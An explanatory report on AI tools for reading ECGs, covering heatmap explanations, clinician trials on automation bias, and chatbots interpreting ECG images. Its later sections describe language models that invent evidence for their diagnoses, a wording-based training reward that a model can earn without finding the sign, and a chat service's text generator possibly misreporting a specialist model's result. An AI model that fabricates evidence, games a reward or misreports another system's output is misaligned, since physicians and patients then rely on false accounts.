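The wording of the output needs testing too. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites research in which telling people what to do biased their decisions more than giving them descriptive evidence. An output of "Order an echocardiogram" might therefore produce more overreliance than "low EF suspected", but it might also get more of the useful scans done.

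Researchers would have to weight the results by how often each error occurs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a false flag raises the share of healthy patients scanned by 25 percentage points, and that a false "not suspected" lowers the share of sick patients scanned by 15 points. Among 1,000 people, 50 of them with structural heart disease, EchoNext would produce about 236 false flags and 13 misses. The false flags would lead to about 59 needless scans, and the misses to about two missed diagnoses. If a missed diagnosis is 19 times as bad as a needless scan, the two missed diagnoses do about two-thirds as much harm as the 59 scans. An experiment that tested only false flags would leave out the harm from missed diagnoses. A full account would also count the scans prompted by correct flags.

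Clinicians would probably order more scans for cases on a screen than they do at work, because those cases leave out the practical obstacles that discouraged EAGLE clinicians from acting on alerts. NewYork-Presbyterian says that EchoNext's developers have launched a trial in eight emergency departments, where researchers could count real orders. They could not ethically show clinicians false outputs there on purpose, so they would have to wait for the model to make mistakes, then scan the patients it had not flagged to find the ones it missed.

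## Whether heatmaps and other explanations help clinicians judge an output

A physician who could see why a network flagged an ECG might catch more of its errors. Developers therefore often add an explanation to the output, usually a saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which parts of the ECG most influenced the result. Such a map can misrepresent how the network reached its output, and even an accurate map may not help the physician. For ECGs, researchers have studied the accuracy of these maps much more thoroughly than their effect on physicians' decisions.

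### How software makes the maps

The simplest method measures how much the score would change if one voltage in the recording changed slightly. If *f*(*x*) is the network's score for the ECG *x*, and *x*ᵢ is the voltage in one lead at one instant, the gradient map gives that point the value:

*S*ᵢ = |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|

The software then shades the points with the largest values. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from several slightly noisy copies of the ECG to reduce speckle.

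A gradient map can leave out the very feature that produced the score. Suppose an invented model's score rises evenly with ST elevation and reaches its maximum of 1 at two millimetres. If a patient has three millimetres, a slight change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the map leaves the ST segment blank. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline *b*, often a flat line, and adding up the gradients as the baseline gradually turns into the patient's ECG:

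IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's ECG. In the example, the gradient is ½ for the first two-thirds of the way and zero after that, so the ST elevation gets 3 × ½ × ⅔ = 1, the whole score. The values for all the points in an ECG add up to the patient's score minus the baseline's score, and a different baseline gives a different map.

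Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the patterns that the network's last convolutional layer detects, rather than from the raw signal. It weights each pattern by how strongly the model's score depends on it, then adds the weighted patterns together. That layer has far fewer time steps than the original signal, so the heatmap shows a blurred band that may cover several waves.

Masking, which needs no gradients, involves removing part of the ECG, running the network again and recording how far the score falls. Suppose a network gives an ECG a score of 0.80 for a blocked artery. Replacing lead V2 with a flat line lowers the score to 0.78, so V2 gets an influence of 0.02. Replacing only V3 lowers it to 0.77, an influence of 0.03. Replacing both lowers the score to 0.20, even though neither lead seems to matter when tested alone. The two electrodes sit next to each other and pick up the same abnormality,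 so the network needs only one of them to give a high score.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a lead's contribution over every order in which the leads could be added. V2 adds 0.57 if it comes before V3 and 0.02 if after, for an average of 0.295. V3 averages 0.305, and together they account for the full fall of 0.60. Twelve leads have 4,096 possible combinations, but thousands of separate voltages have far too many to try, so the software tries only a sample.

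### Factor models and counterfactual tracings

All these maps show where an important feature is but not what it is. *Signal or noise* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a highlighted T wave, which could indicate that the wave's height, its shape or the length of the QT interval (from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave) matters. Two other approaches are meant to be more specific.

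A factor model compresses each ECG into a short list of numbers, and a second network, the decoder, redraws the tracing from them. Developers train both networks until the redrawn ECG closely matches the original. They can then predict a disease from these numbers with a simple formula that shows how much each one contributed. To find out what a number represents, they change only that number and see how the redrawn ECG changes. For example, the T wave might flatten, or the gap between the P wave and the QRS complex might widen. However, one number may alter several waves at once, and information lost in compression can't contribute to the prediction.

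A counterfactual tracing is a version of the patient's ECG altered so that the model gives a different output. *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) makes one by swapping in pieces of a real ECG with a different diagnosis, using as few as possible to change the model's output. Abnormal ECGs needed an average of 2.93 swaps, each covering a stretch of one lead. Medical experts gave the results an average rating of 3.69 out of 5 for how far they clarified the diagnostic criteria.

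Only four of the examples received mostly unfavourable ratings from the experts. In two of these, the explanation was supposed to turn an abnormally slow heartbeat into a normal one, but the altered ECG still had a rate of about 50 beats a minute. Li and colleagues partly attribute this to inconsistent labels in the training data. Those two tracings may still accurately show that the network does not judge heart rate the way a physician does. Experts who rate an explanation by how well it fits the textbook will give a low rating to one that accurately shows a network departing from the textbook.

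Other counterfactual methods can also produce implausible changes without showing whether the network or the explanation is wrong. *ExECG* (2026) shows changes to a waveform raising a network's probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712, though some of the changes have no clear connection with the condition. In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), three practitioners were concerned when a tracing went from "normal" to "heart attack" through changes in chest leads that did not fit the known location of the damage. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) includes networks that predict simple measurements such as T-wave height. Researchers know in advance what a correct counterfactual should change for these networks, so they can test the explanation method separately.

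### Whether the maps match the network

Arends and colleagues tested 12 kinds of map on 90 networks, ten for each of nine findings that physicians can read from an ECG, such as atrial fibrillation and bundle branch block. The labels came from the rule-based 12SL program, with a physician's corrections where available. All the networks performed well, with an average AUC above 0.95 for every finding. The findings also have well-known signs, so this should have been a fairly easy test for the maps.

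In one experiment, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This erased what the network had learned about atrial fibrillation, so its heatmaps should no longer have resembled the originals. For most methods, almost no resemblance remained. Simple gradient maps, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some resemblance, so part of what they show does not come from anything the network learned. The researchers tested only one network.

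They also distorted the points that each map ranked highest, 1% of the recording at a time, until they had altered 30% of it. If the network relies on those points, its performance should drop quickly. The AUC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad, which is no better than guessing, and to about 0.65 with simple gradients. It was still 0.92 with Grad-CAM, so most of what Grad-CAM highlighted was not necessary for the network's predictions.

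SmoothGrad did best in the distortion test but failed the test with random weights. It may highlight steep parts of the waveform that almost any network would respond to, whatever its training. A developer who reported only the distortion test could make SmoothGrad look very reliable.

Heatmaps of the same ECG and the same network also differed greatly between families of explanation methods. The methods measure different things, so they can disagree without all being wrong. But a physician normally sees only one map and can't tell that another method would have shaded a different wave.

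The maps also varied when the researchers used the same method but retrained the network from a different random start. For most methods, the average correlation between these maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. This is weaker evidence against the maps, because two equally accurate networks may really use different features. But it means a shaded region shows what one network used, which may not be where the disease usually appears.

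*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports better results. Removing the 20% of the signal that its maps ranked highest reduced the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% when the ranking was random. The maps also changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's weights, so some maps evidently contain information about the network. However, the paper's breakdown of which waves mattered covers only correctly classified recordings, and a physician most needs a reliable map when the network is wrong.

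Both studies covered conditions visible on the ECG. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) adds that Arends and colleagues used data from one hospital and one type of network, so other networks might produce more stable maps.

### What physicians do with a marked ECG

Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me*, tested how much physicians gain from marks on an ECG that are always in the right place. At the University Hospital in Würzburg, Germany, 23 physicians with an average of four years' experience read nine ECGs each. Three were plain, three had the relevant segments marked, and three came with a written diagnosis. All the marks and diagnoses were correct. The researchers had prepared them without a neural network but told the physicians that they came from a very good, though imperfect, algorithm. An eye tracker recorded where the physicians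 looked.

| | Plain ECG | Relevant segments marked | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |

The marks clearly changed where the physicians looked, but the ten-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The study had usable accuracy data from only 21 physicians, too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Still, physicians who looked longer at the relevant segments were no more accurate in any of the three conditions, so finding the right place on the tracing may not have been their main difficulty.

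The written diagnosis helped most, but physicians still got a fifth of those answers wrong, even though the diagnosis shown was always right. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some physicians rejected the diagnosis because they couldn't find the evidence for it on the tracing, and that combining the diagnosis with marks on the tracing might help. Evidence from chest X-rays offers some support for the combination. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that internal medicine and emergency physicians read X-rays more accurately after receiving AI advice with the relevant area marked, while radiologists improved only slightly.

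Many of the Würzburg physicians found the marks distracting and hard to ignore. A misplaced mark would therefore be harmful, but the experiment did not include any.

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) showed three clinicians 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain, along with saliency maps from a network that detects blocked arteries. On a scale from −3 to +3, the clinicians rated the maps' helpfulness at 0.66 and their own confidence in the network's predictions at 1.71. The maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads had obvious ST changes. The clinicians could see this mismatch but were still fairly confident in the predictions, perhaps because their own readings were about as accurate as the network's.

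Most other studies of ECG explanations have collected opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on Shapley values increased their trust in a prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system. The survey did not measure whether the reports improved their diagnoses. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, 23 clinicians in England valued explanations but did not consider them essential if the system was accurate. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* concludes that heatmaps usually reassure clinicians without changing how they manage the patient.

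A randomised experiment could measure the effect of a heatmap directly. Bauer (2025), in *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, registered one with about 130 physicians and medical students. Everyone receives a network's estimate of the probability of a heart attack, and half also see a Grad-CAM heatmap. The registration contains no results. The experiment measures accuracy and how closely participants' estimates match the network's. A closer match could mean better judgement if the network was right, or more automation bias if it was wrong.

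### The Queen of Hearts heatmap

Queen of Hearts, the model for detecting blocked arteries, has its own heatmap. According to Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* (2025), the software scores each lead by removing it and measuring how much the prediction changes. It also shades the background of the tracing blue, using darker shades for segments that mattered more. The company's description does not explain how the software calculates the shading.

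When leads are removed one at a time, two neighbouring leads that contain the same sign of a blockage may both get low scores, as in the earlier example with V2 and V3. The limb leads overlap even more, because the ECG machine calculates four of them from the other two. A physician who sees an obviously abnormal T wave in a lead with a low score could wrongly conclude that the model had not detected it.

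The heatmap is most likely to help a physician who already knows the subtle signs of a blocked artery. In one of the company's examples, the ST elevation is too small to meet the STEMI criteria, but the T waves in the leads facing the bottom of the heart are clearly enlarged. A trained reader can follow the shading to those T waves and compare their size with that of the preceding QRS complexes. A physician who hasn't learned to recognise enlarged T waves may see only blue shading over what looks like a normal wave.

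Powerful Medical, the maker of PMcardio, says in the press release *AI-Powered Electrocardiogram Improves Heart Attack Detection and Could Help Save Lives Faster* that its visual explanations help clinicians "better understand and trust the AI's findings". The release cites no experiment comparing clinicians who saw the heatmap with clinicians who saw only the alert. The company reports 68% fewer false STEMI alerts at a hospital in Aalst, Belgium, but that figure is for the whole platform, so it can't show what the heatmap contributed. The company's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG* warns that some features may be unavailable in some regions, so a hospital may have the alert without the heatmap.

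### More trust in wrong outputs too

The maker may well be right that the heatmap builds trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI outputs on medical images. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found an increase. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the unfavourable studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The two favourable studies used explanations designed to discourage quick agreement, for example by presenting contrasting arguments.

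The review also classifies 23 of 34 studies as showing better diagnostic decisions, but some of the comparisons were with clinicians who had no AI, so the improvement may have come from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. In an experiment with brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the small further gain from the map could be due to chance.

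In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI assistance. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 73% of the time, explanations raised accuracy by about 3.3 points on average.

With those effects, explanations would raise average accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 44% of the time. In Swedish emergency departments, 51% of Queen of Hearts' flags were correct, which is slightly above that threshold. At a prevalence of 5%, only 13.5% of EchoNext's flags would be correct, and explanations would lower accuracy on flagged patients by about 3.4 percentage points. Explanations that simply make outputs more persuasive do the most harm when most outputs are wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain because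 physicians reading ECG flags may respond differently from these students.

Clinicians may not notice when an explanation is bad. In the Siena ECG experiment, Cabitza and colleagues found no significant difference between readers' ratings of correct and incorrect explanations. Readers who rated the explanations highly also tended to trust such systems more at the end of the experiment (correlation 0.71). A cardiologist wrote these explanations, and heatmaps could be less convincing, so the result may not apply to them. But heatmaps might also be harder to fault, because shading a wave doesn't specify anything about it. In Jabbour's experiment on respiratory failure, visual explanations hardly reduced the harm from biased predictions.

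### When a map leaves nothing to check

A physician can use a heatmap to check a model's output only if they know what the disease looks like at the highlighted spot. If a heatmap for atrial fibrillation highlights the stretch before each QRS complex, the physician can look there for P waves. But if a heatmap for low ejection fraction highlights the QRS complex itself, which every ECG has, the physician has no reliable rule for telling from it whether the ejection fraction is low.

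Predicting a patient's sex from the ECG is a useful comparison because the answer is easy to confirm in other ways. In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, a network distinguished men's ECGs from women's with over 90% accuracy, and its maps highlighted the downward slope of the R wave, the tall spike in the QRS complex. Even if the maps accurately show what the network used, few physicians could tell a patient's sex from that slope. The network may be responding to a slight difference in steepness, or to steepness combined with something elsewhere on the tracing.

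A map can also look medically sensible when the flag is false. Shaulian and colleagues report that maps for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy mostly highlight the ST segment and T wave, which a thickened heart muscle often alters. Abnormal potassium, some drugs and poor blood supply to the heart alter them too, so a false flag caused by one of these could come with the same convincing map. Physicians could use the maps to tell true flags from false ones only if the maps differed in a way they could see.

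A heatmap that contains no useful information could still seem to help in a trial. When most outputs are right and physicians overturn some at random, even a map that shaded random parts of the ECG could lower the error rate by making physicians overturn fewer outputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues call for randomised studies that compare AI predictions alone with predictions plus explanations and count how often clinicians override errors. Adding a group that sees maps from a network with random weights would show whether the content of the map matters at all.

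Even when a model flags a condition that physicians can't see on the ECG, a heatmap can reveal some bad reasons for the flag. If the map accurately shows what the model relied on, and the shading falls mainly on electrical interference or on a lead with a loose electrode, the physician has good reason to repeat the ECG. Shading on a clean, plausible wave is much weaker evidence that the flag is correct, because it can accompany a false flag as well as a true one.

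A counterfactual tracing could give the physician more to check. If it showed that a narrower QRS complex would remove a low-EF flag, the physician could measure the complex and confirm that it is wide. But many people with a wide QRS complex have a normal EF, so the measurement would confirm only the feature that triggered the flag.

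## Multimodal language models that read ECG images

Physicians can photograph an ECG, send it to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and get a diagnosis with reasons in ordinary language. These chatbots run on multimodal language models, which are neural networks that accept pictures and text and reply in text. A written reason gives a physician more to check than a heatmap does, because the physician can use a ruler to check a claim such as "the ST segment rises 2 mm in V3". In studies published up to August 2026, however, general chatbots often got such details wrong, and models trained on ECGs usually did better.

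### From picture to sentence

A general model first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. An image encoder, which is a neural network, turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a further layer converts these into the form the model uses for words. The text generator then uses the converted picture and the user's question to write the answer one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each according to how likely it is to follow everything before it.

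Fine detail can disappear early in this process. Suppose an ECG fills a sheet 297 mm wide and the chatbot shrinks the picture to 1,000 pixels across. Each millimetre then spans about 3.4 pixels, and half a millimetre of ST depression spans less than two. A patch 28 pixels wide covers about eight millimetres, so the encoder has to preserve that shift while summarising everything else in the patch. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, think this compression may blur ST segments and T waves but leave coarser features, such as the width of the QRS complex, intact.

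The text generator causes other problems. Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so they can give different answers for the same image. And once a model has written "left bundle branch block", it becomes likely to list the textbook signs of that condition, whether or not they appear on the tracing.

### Models trained on ECGs

Some developers have trained language models specifically on ECGs. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images*, trained PULSE on over a million examples of ECG images with instructions and answers. Its average accuracy was 15% to 30% better than that of the general models of the time. Other models take the recorded voltages instead of an image. *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) describes several, including Q-HEART, which also looks up similar ECGs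 before answering. GEM takes both the image and the voltages.

GEM passes the ECG signal through a connection designed for images, and its diagnostic score fell by 28% when it received only the signal. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model with separate connections for the signal and the image, and randomly withheld one of them during training. ECG-R1 outperformed GEM even when ECG-R1 was missing either input and GEM had both.

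On 2,381 test ECGs, ECG-R1 scored 80.3 out of 100 for diagnosis, GEM scored 74.7, and PULSE scored 66.1. General-purpose models did much worse: GPT-5.1 scored 31.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.4. Another language model graded the answers, but cardiologists who rated a sample for factual accuracy also preferred ECG-R1, giving it 4.34 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for GPT-5.1.

### How well general chatbots read ECGs

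In *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues (2026) tested six general chatbots in July and August 2025. They used 70 ECGs from consecutive patients on a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen, Germany, and asked nine questions about each. ChatGPT-5 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.1 answered 74.6%.

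Those percentages are misleadingly high because most patients don't have most of the abnormalities. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this, and a model that always answers "no" scores 50%. ChatGPT-5 scored 61.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50.1%. No chatbot found more than 1 of the 9 cases of atrial fibrillation, 10 of the 22 cases of prolonged QT interval, or 3 of the 14 cases of ST changes that suggest poor blood supply.

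PULSE scored 64.4% on the same ECGs, barely ahead of ChatGPT-5, but was much better at reading rhythm (up to 86.3%, compared with at most 55.8% for the general chatbots). Its overall lead was far larger in Jin's test. The two studies used different questions and scoring methods, but specialised models may also do best on ECGs that resemble their training data.

In a study published in April 2026, Stelling and colleagues showed 13 ECGs five times each to newer general models (Grok 4.1, ERNIE 5.0, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table compares the range of the models' scores with the score from always giving the most common answer.

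| Task | Five chatbots | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| QRS complex narrow or wide | 66.2–90.8% | 84.6% |
| Rhythm regular or irregular | 66.2–83.1% | 84.6% |
| QT interval, corrected for heart rate | 38.5–67.7% | 69.2% |
| ST segment and T wave | 20.0–41.5% | 61.5% |

Only ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on any task than always giving the most common answer, and only for QRS width. The average error in heart rate ranged from 14.8 beats a minute for ChatGPT-5.3 to 46.7 for Grok 4.1. Even the smaller error could cause a normal rate of 90 to be reported as an abnormally fast 105. Besides missing disease, the chatbots misread normal findings. The best score for the ST segment and T wave implies that the model gave a wrong answer at least a third of the time when both were normal.

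With 13 ECGs, these scores are rough. The researchers, most of whom work in plastic surgery, also reviewed the reference answers themselves.

*Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, published in September 2025, tested how well a November 2024 version of GPT-4o detected heart attacks on 928 ECG images. The model was right on 66%, while always answering "no heart attack" would have been right on 74%. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, the study that compared Queen of Hearts with emergency physicians on 36 ECGs, also tested two newer models on those ECGs in February 2026. ChatGPT 5.2 was right on 67% and Gemini 3 Pro on 56%. The two studies used different ECGs, so these scores don't show whether the newer models had improved. The table counts the majority answer for each chatbot and each group of five physicians.

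| Reader | Occlusions found, of 24 | False alarms, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 4 |
| Emergency specialists | 16 | 1 |
| Emergency residents | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 1 |

ChatGPT 5.2 came close to the specialists, and Gemini 3 Pro came close to the residents. The clearest gap is between Queen of Hearts and all the others. However, the 36 ECGs come from a 2013 study that put them online, so the chatbots' training data may have included them.

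Models also did poorly in two later benchmarks. In *CardioBench* (2026), published in July, they did worst at reading ECGs, with a best score of 20.15, compared with 35.19 to 51.68 for other heart images. *Multimodal large language models demonstrate consistently low accuracy for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026), a study of 599 cases, was presented at a cardiology congress in August. Companies have released more capable models since these tests, so current chatbots may read ECGs better than the scores suggest.

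### Reasons that do not come from the tracing

A model can diagnose an ECG correctly but invent the evidence. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could support their diagnoses with evidence from the tracing, using over 6,400 clear-cut ECGs and 17 diagnoses. For left bundle branch block, for example, the model first answers whether the ECG shows the condition. It then chooses a relevant sign, such as a wide QRS complex, decides whether this patient has it, locates it on the recording, picks the range that the measurement falls in, and decides whether the evidence is now sufficient. It repeats these steps for every sign the diagnosis requires.

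Two physicians took the same test on a sample of the ECGs. The table gives results for the 73 that came from PTB-XL, a public database.

| Reader | First yes-or-no answer correct | Every later step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 6.8% |
| GEM | 79.5% | 2.7% |
| ECG-R1 | 84.9% | 8.2% |
| General practitioner | 86.3% | 56.2% |
| Internal medicine specialist | 86.3% | 71.2% |

ECG-R1 diagnosed almost as well as the physicians but could rarely justify its answers. The last column makes the gap look larger than it is because cases average about eight steps, so a reader who got each step right 90% of the time would complete only 43% of cases. But the models also did badly on individual steps. Gemini 3 Flash was right 96% of the time when choosing which sign to look for, but only 36% of the time when choosing the measurement range. Both physicians chose the right range at least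 95% of the time.

The researchers also replaced each ECG with one from a patient with a different diagnosis. Across all the PTB-XL cases, Gemini 3 Flash got every step right in 6.8% of cases with the correct ECG and 5.4% with the wrong one. The accuracy of its first answers fell from 63.7% to 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The ECG image influenced the model's diagnosis somewhat but had little effect on whether the model could support it.

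When Oh and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash all the correct findings, it reached the right diagnosis about 92% of the time. When such a model's explanation is wrong, it is therefore likely to combine sound textbook logic with a false observation. Physicians who only ask whether the explanation makes sense will miss the error, so they need to check the stated measurements against the tracing. The result also suggests having a rule-based program measure the waves and using the language model only to discuss the measurements. This arrangement would be right about 92% of the time at best, because the program's measurements are sometimes wrong.

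How developers produce training examples may be partly to blame. According to Oh and colleagues, a language model with no access to the ECG signals wrote the instructions and answers used to train PULSE. Jin and colleagues tried to avoid this by basing ECG-R1's training examples on measurements and textbook thresholds, then rewarding the model for including key phrases from a reference answer. But the reward depends only on wording, so a model can earn it by naming a sign that usually accompanies the diagnosis without finding that sign on the tracing.

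General chatbots also give faulty reasoning when they explain their answers in free text. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* reports that in the 928-image study, the reasoning was completely inaccurate in 54% of Gemini's cases and 58% of ChatGPT's.

### Repeated answers, confidence and picture quality

A physician might ask a chatbot the same question twice to check its answer. Stelling and colleagues measured how consistent each chatbot's answers were over five runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 0.73, but the least accurate, with 52.3% of its answers correct. ERNIE 5.0 was the most accurate, at 64.9%, but its agreement was just 0.03. A model could get scores like ERNIE's by nearly always giving the most common answer, with a few random exceptions. Asking twice can therefore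 reveal an error if the answers conflict, but getting the same answer again doesn't show that it is correct.

The chatbots' stated confidence also did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the 36-ECG study, Gemini 3 Pro reported an average confidence of 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT 5.2's averages were lower and only slightly further apart, at 75.1% and 72.7%.

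The image itself can also mislead a chatbot. Soubh and colleagues used clean, high-resolution images, and Oh and colleagues generated theirs from the signal with software, so their scores don't reflect the glare, creases and odd angles of phone photographs. PULSE's developers included realistic flaws in their training images, but general chatbots may not have been trained on such images. One way to test for this problem is to show a model two versions of the same ECG, since a change in its answer can't be due to the patient's heart. *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification* (2026) did this with GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

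Cropping a photograph of an ECG can cause a misreading even when the picture is sharp, because it can remove the printed paper speed. Some hospitals print ECGs at 25 mm per second and others at 50. At 50 mm per second, a normal QRS complex lasting 80 milliseconds is 4 mm wide. If a chatbot uses 25 mm per second instead, it will calculate a duration of 160 milliseconds, which is clearly abnormal. Soubh and colleagues prevented this error by stating the speed in their question.

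They also removed the machine's printed interpretation from every image. A physician who photographs the whole printout includes that interpretation, and the chatbot may repeat it. The physician could then mistake a single error by the rule-based program for agreement between two independent readers.

### Flawed chatbot advice in a randomised trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested how much wrong chatbot advice affects physicians. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original advice, while the other received a version with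 errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

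These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came entirely from the other three cases, where it was about 23 points. That gap may have been larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted it.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a course in AI. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. No group worked without the chatbot, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

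The trial's cases were written descriptions with no ECG reading task, so they provide little evidence of how often physicians would accept a chatbot's misreading of a tracing. Physicians given a written case already have the facts and have to judge the chatbot's reasoning. A chatbot reading an ECG may reason well from a misread tracing, so the physician has to look at the tracing again. Physicians who read ECGs well might catch more errors than the trial suggests, and weaker readers might catch fewer. The Brno experiment with wrong ECG diagnoses is closer to this situation, but those diagnoses came without a persuasive explanation. Researchers could next show physicians the same wrong diagnosis with and without a chatbot's explanation of the waves.

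### Chat services that call an ECG model

A chat service can avoid the weaknesses of its own image reader by sending the ECG to a specialised model and reporting the result. In June 2026, Pathway Labs announced that EchoNext, the FDA-cleared model it markets, would be available through OpenEvidence, a chat service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Pathway Labs says over 500,000 US physicians use OpenEvidence. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* described the tool as coming soon, but NewYork-Presbyterian now says clinicians can submit an ECG there and receive a prediction of structural heart disease.

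This arrangement can combine the output of two very different systems in one reply. In an invented example, the reply reads, "EchoNext suspects structural heart disease. The tall QRS complexes in V5 point to thickened heart muscle. Arrange an echocardiogram within two weeks." Only the first sentence could be EchoNext's result, because EchoNext produces only a flag and the names of specific diseases. A physician who knows this can attribute any statement about waves, causes or treatment to the text generator, or to a source it has cited.

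The first sentence is harder to verify. A text generator could write it without calling EchoNext, or could misreport what EchoNext returned. Neither Pathway Labs' announcement nor TechTarget's report explains how OpenEvidence labels the model's output.

Soubh and colleagues had a similar problem when they sent ECGs to Grok-4 through another company's platform, Perplexity, which sometimes passed them to ChatGPT-4 without telling the user. The researchers learned of the fault only when the company disclosed it, and they had to discard the Grok-4 results. A busy physician would be unlikely to notice such a switch either.

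The mix-up would be especially dangerous for a condition that physicians cannot see on the tracing. A physician can catch a chatbot's false report of a regular rhythm by looking at the tracing. But if the call to EchoNext fails and the text generator writes "no sign of structural heart disease" instead, the physician cannot detect the error that way. EchoNext also misses some cases, but its error rate is known.

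A service could show which results come from EchoNext by displaying them in a separate box that the text generator cannot edit. The box would need the model's name and version, the patient and time of the ECG, and a plain error message if the model did not run. Without such a box, a physician can check the source by submitting the same ECG file again. A network with fixed weights should return the same flag, so a different one means that something else in the service affected the answer. An identical flag is weaker evidence, because a text generator can also produce the same answer twice.

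In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced a feature that grades the quality of the published research behind each reply (OpenEvidence, 2026). A high grade next to an EchoNext result would describe the cited studies, but it would not confirm that EchoNext had analysed this patient's ECG or that the flag was correct.

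## Verifying an output that cannot be checked on the tracing

Nobody can confirm a low-EF flag by rereading the ECG, but a physician can check whether the recording was suitable for the model and whether the patient's other tests fit the flag, and can order an echocardiogram. These checks settle individual cases, but to learn how often the model is wrong, a hospital has to compare the model's outputs with test results from many patients. The obvious way to make that comparison badly distorts the result.

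### The recording

Some ECGs fall outside a product's permitted use, and a physician can recognise many of them. The FDA (2025) summary for Anumana's low-EF software, a commercial descendant of the 2019 Mayo model, excludes ECGs with a paced rhythm. The FDA (2026) summary for EchoNext excludes all patients with implanted pacemakers, a slightly larger group because a pacemaker may not be firing during the recording.

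Anumana's software can also return "Error" instead of a result. In the Anumana-funded study *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected ECGs from 16,000 patients at four US institutions. Of these, 2,040 (13%) failed the quality checks, 1,719 because of a filter setting on the ECG machine. Staff can change the setting and record again, but if nobody does, those patients get no flag even if their EF is low. Sensitivity was 84.5% on the ECGs that passed, but 76.5% when the researchers counted every rejected ECG as a wrong answer. The lower figure is closer to the share of patients with low EF that a hospital with such machines would find.

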